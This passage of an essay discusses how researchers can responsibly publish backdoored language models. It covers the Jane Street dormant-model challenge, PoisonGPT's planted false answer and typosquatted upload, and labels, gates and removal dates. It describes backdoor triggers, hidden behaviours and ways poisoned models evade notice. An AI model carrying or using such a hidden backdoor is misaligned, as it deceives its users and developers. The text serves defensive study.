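Antivirus companies solved part of this problem with the EICAR test file, a short, harmless piece of text that they agreed to detect as a virus. A Hugging Face employee used the same idea in the public repository *mcpotato/42-eicar-street*, which contains EICAR files and a small pickle file that the scanner marks "Unsafe". Hugging Face uses the repository as an example in its documentation. Anyone can use it to check that the warnings appear, without real malware.

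The repository is a weaker example of labelling because mcpotato provided no model card. Visitors can rely only on the scanner's warnings and file names such as "danger.dat" and "eicar_test_file".

Weight-level backdoors have no equivalent of EICAR, the agreed piece of text that antivirus products can look for. Researchers need to test whether a detector can find backdoors that nobody agreed on beforehand. The nearest substitute is a real backdoor with a harmless result, such as the game or the golden ratio in Jane Street's models.

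A backdoor can be hard to find even if its effect is harmless. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, the entrant Adam Kruger announced in March 2026 that all three large models had been solved. Kruger believed that the right triggers made the models abandon their safety training. When Jane Street released its answers in May, the write-up gained a correction that all of Kruger's answers were wrong. Kruger's analysis of the first model's weights had pointed to the dots and letter Os that make up the real trigger, but Kruger had discarded them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead.

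The contest therefore taught entrants about detection without planting anything dangerous. Keeping the harmless behaviour secret also had a drawback, because Kruger expected sabotage and mistook ordinary faults in the models for the backdoor. A company could make the same mistake with a demonstration model and waste time investigating behaviour that the demonstrator never planted.

Harmless payloads work less well for showing how serious an attack could be. Training a model to recite the golden ratio does not prove that it could be trained to insert a security flaw as reliably, because one behaviour may be harder to train than the other. A researcher can test the dangerous version privately and release only the harmless one, but readers must then take the private results on trust.

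Even a harmless test payload that runs when a model is loaded adds to scanners' alerts. Protect AI flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code does, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. A researcher who uploads a payload that only prints a greeting should therefore expect the same warning as for a malicious one.

### Removal dates

A demonstrator can announce when a model will come down. This limits new downloads and spares the owner from maintaining the page for years. If downloads were spread evenly over a year, removing the model after a week would prevent about 98% of them. The benefit would be smaller for a well-publicised demonstration, which probably gets many of its downloads in the first few days.

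Removing a model on a fixed date doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and it takes the model away from later researchers. If other people need to study the model, a gated repository with a review date is usually better, because the owner can check whether anyone still uses the model before deciding whether to close the repository.

Short removal deadlines suit tests with a known end. The owner can delete a file used for a scanner test once the scan finishes, but a bug hunter waiting for Huntr's review may need to keep the file available for 45 days or more. After removal, the owner should leave a page that explains what the model was and lists its file hashes, so that anyone who finds a copy can identify it.

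### What a good label contains

A single warning at the top of a model card is easy to miss. A careful demonstrator repeats it in several places, because people and programs access models in different ways.

| Part of the label | What to put there | What happens when someone copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | A plain word such as "backdoored" | Anyone who uploads the model again can change it |
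| Model card | A warning in the first sentence, then the trigger, the behaviour, the original model and a contact | It survives only if the copier includes it |
| Metadata | A tag that websites and programs can read | It usually disappears with the card, where Hugging Face stores it |
| File names | The same plain warning in the name of each weight file | They survive a download, but renaming or conversion can remove the warning |
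| File hash | The checksum of each file, published in the card and the paper | It identifies exact copies even under a new name, but not compressed or retrained ones |
| The triggered answer | A sentence identifying the model as a demonstration | It may survive compression and renaming; further training could remove it |

A backdoored model's file name can warn people about it. One of the ungated test files for Huntr is named "poc_malicious_model.zip", which would still warn someone who found it on a shared drive. An unusual name can also stop a model from loading by accident, since many tools look for standard names such as "model.safetensors". Researchers who want the file can rename it in a minute.

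Metadata could be more useful if hubs supported a tag for backdoored models. Hugging Face has a "not-for-all-audiences" tag that makes visitors click through a warning before they see a repository, but it introduced the tag for violent and sexual content, and users can turn the warning off. A backdoor tag would help more if the software that loads models also checked for it and paused until the developer confirmed that they wanted to load the model.

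The label should disclose the trigger and the hidden behaviour, so that someone who has already used the model can work out what might have gone wrong. This can help an attacker, but honest users can't check for the backdoor's effects without knowing the trigger. Contest organisers have a reason to delay disclosure, but they should say when it will happen. They should also name the original model so that defenders can compare it with the backdoored one. According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, Jane Street left entrants to discover that its large models were based on DeepSeek-V3.

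The last option in the table is to build the warning into the model's weights, so that it appears in the output. If PoisonGPT had answered that Gagarin landed on the moon and then added that this was a planted error, a pupil would have seen the warning even in a copy with no model card. The warning would spoil a test of whether people notice the false answer, but not a demonstration that someone can change one answer without changing the others. The demonstrator would have to check that the warning appears reliably.

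### Do labels and gates change what people do?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a backdoor label or a gate makes people handle a model more safely, and the available evidence is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues found that code loading flagged models almost never used protective settings. JFrog found a working payload in an upload marked "do not download", though the uploader evidently did not expect the notice to be enough. Neither result shows what people would have done without a warning.

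BadSeek's download count doesn't settle the question either, since the warning may have attracted researchers who wanted a backdoored model.

A hub could test warning labels and gates at little risk. On models it had already flagged, it could show visitors different labels at random and compare how many downloaded the files. It could also count how many programs stopped loading a model after its owner added a gate. Until someone does this, we can argue for gates mainly from how they work, and for labels by assuming that people read them.

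### The alternatives compared

| Way of showing the backdoor | Accidental use | Copies without a warning | Reuse by attackers | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Prevents it unless the files leak | Prevents them unless the files leak | Prevents it unless the files leak | Readers depend on invited reviewers |
| Gate with manual approval | Prevents most of it | Approved users can still make them | Stops people whom the owner rejects | The owner has to vet every request |
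| Gate with automatic approval | Stops programs without an approved account | Hardly affects them | Hardly affects it | Users have to log in and give contact details |
| Open repository with a full label | Helps people who see the label | Some parts of the label may survive | Does not prevent it | The trigger is no longer secret |
| Hosted demo | Prevents it | Prevents them | Keeps the weights from attackers | Visitors cannot verify the weights; the owner pays for the server |
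| Browser demo with dummy tools | Prevents harm inside the demo | Visitors can save the weights | Does not prevent it | Works best with small models |
| Harmless payload | Limits the harm | The payload stays harmless in exact copies | Forces attackers to retrain the model | Does not prove that a dangerous version would work |
| Fixed removal date | Reduces it after that date | Does not affect existing copies | Does not affect existing copies | Later researchers lose access |

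The measures work best in combination. Limiting access reduces the number of copies, and a harmless payload limits what a leaked copy can do. A label takes little effort to add and is worth including with every option, even a private repository, because private files sometimes leak.

### PoisonGPT without the fake page

Mithril could have supported its finding about benchmarks without a public upload. Huynh and Hardouin could have published the scores and given a few outside researchers manually approved access to the original and edited models, without saying which was which. If the researchers had failed to identify the edited model after a day of questions, that would have been better evidence than a toxic-language test.

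Mithril could have shown the public both models side by side on a hosted page. Visitors would have known that one contained a planted error and could have tried to find it before pressing a button to reveal the answer. The page would have carried Mithril's name, and it could have closed after a month, leaving a recording. Journalists and sceptical programmers could still have tried the attack themselves, but no developer could have loaded the edited model into a school chatbot by mistake.

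Mithril could have tested whether a hub could detect the edited model by asking Hugging Face to examine it in a private repository and disclosing the false answer only after the examination. Hugging Face might have refused, but Mithril would still have had its benchmark evidence.

The imitated name is the hardest part of PoisonGPT to replace, because a labelled demo cannot show whether developers mistype "EleutherAI". Hugging Face could measure this without a backdoored model or a fake account by counting programs' failed requests for the misspelled name. That count would be more informative than PoisonGPT's anonymous downloads, but Mithril could not have collected it alone, and the result might have been uninteresting.
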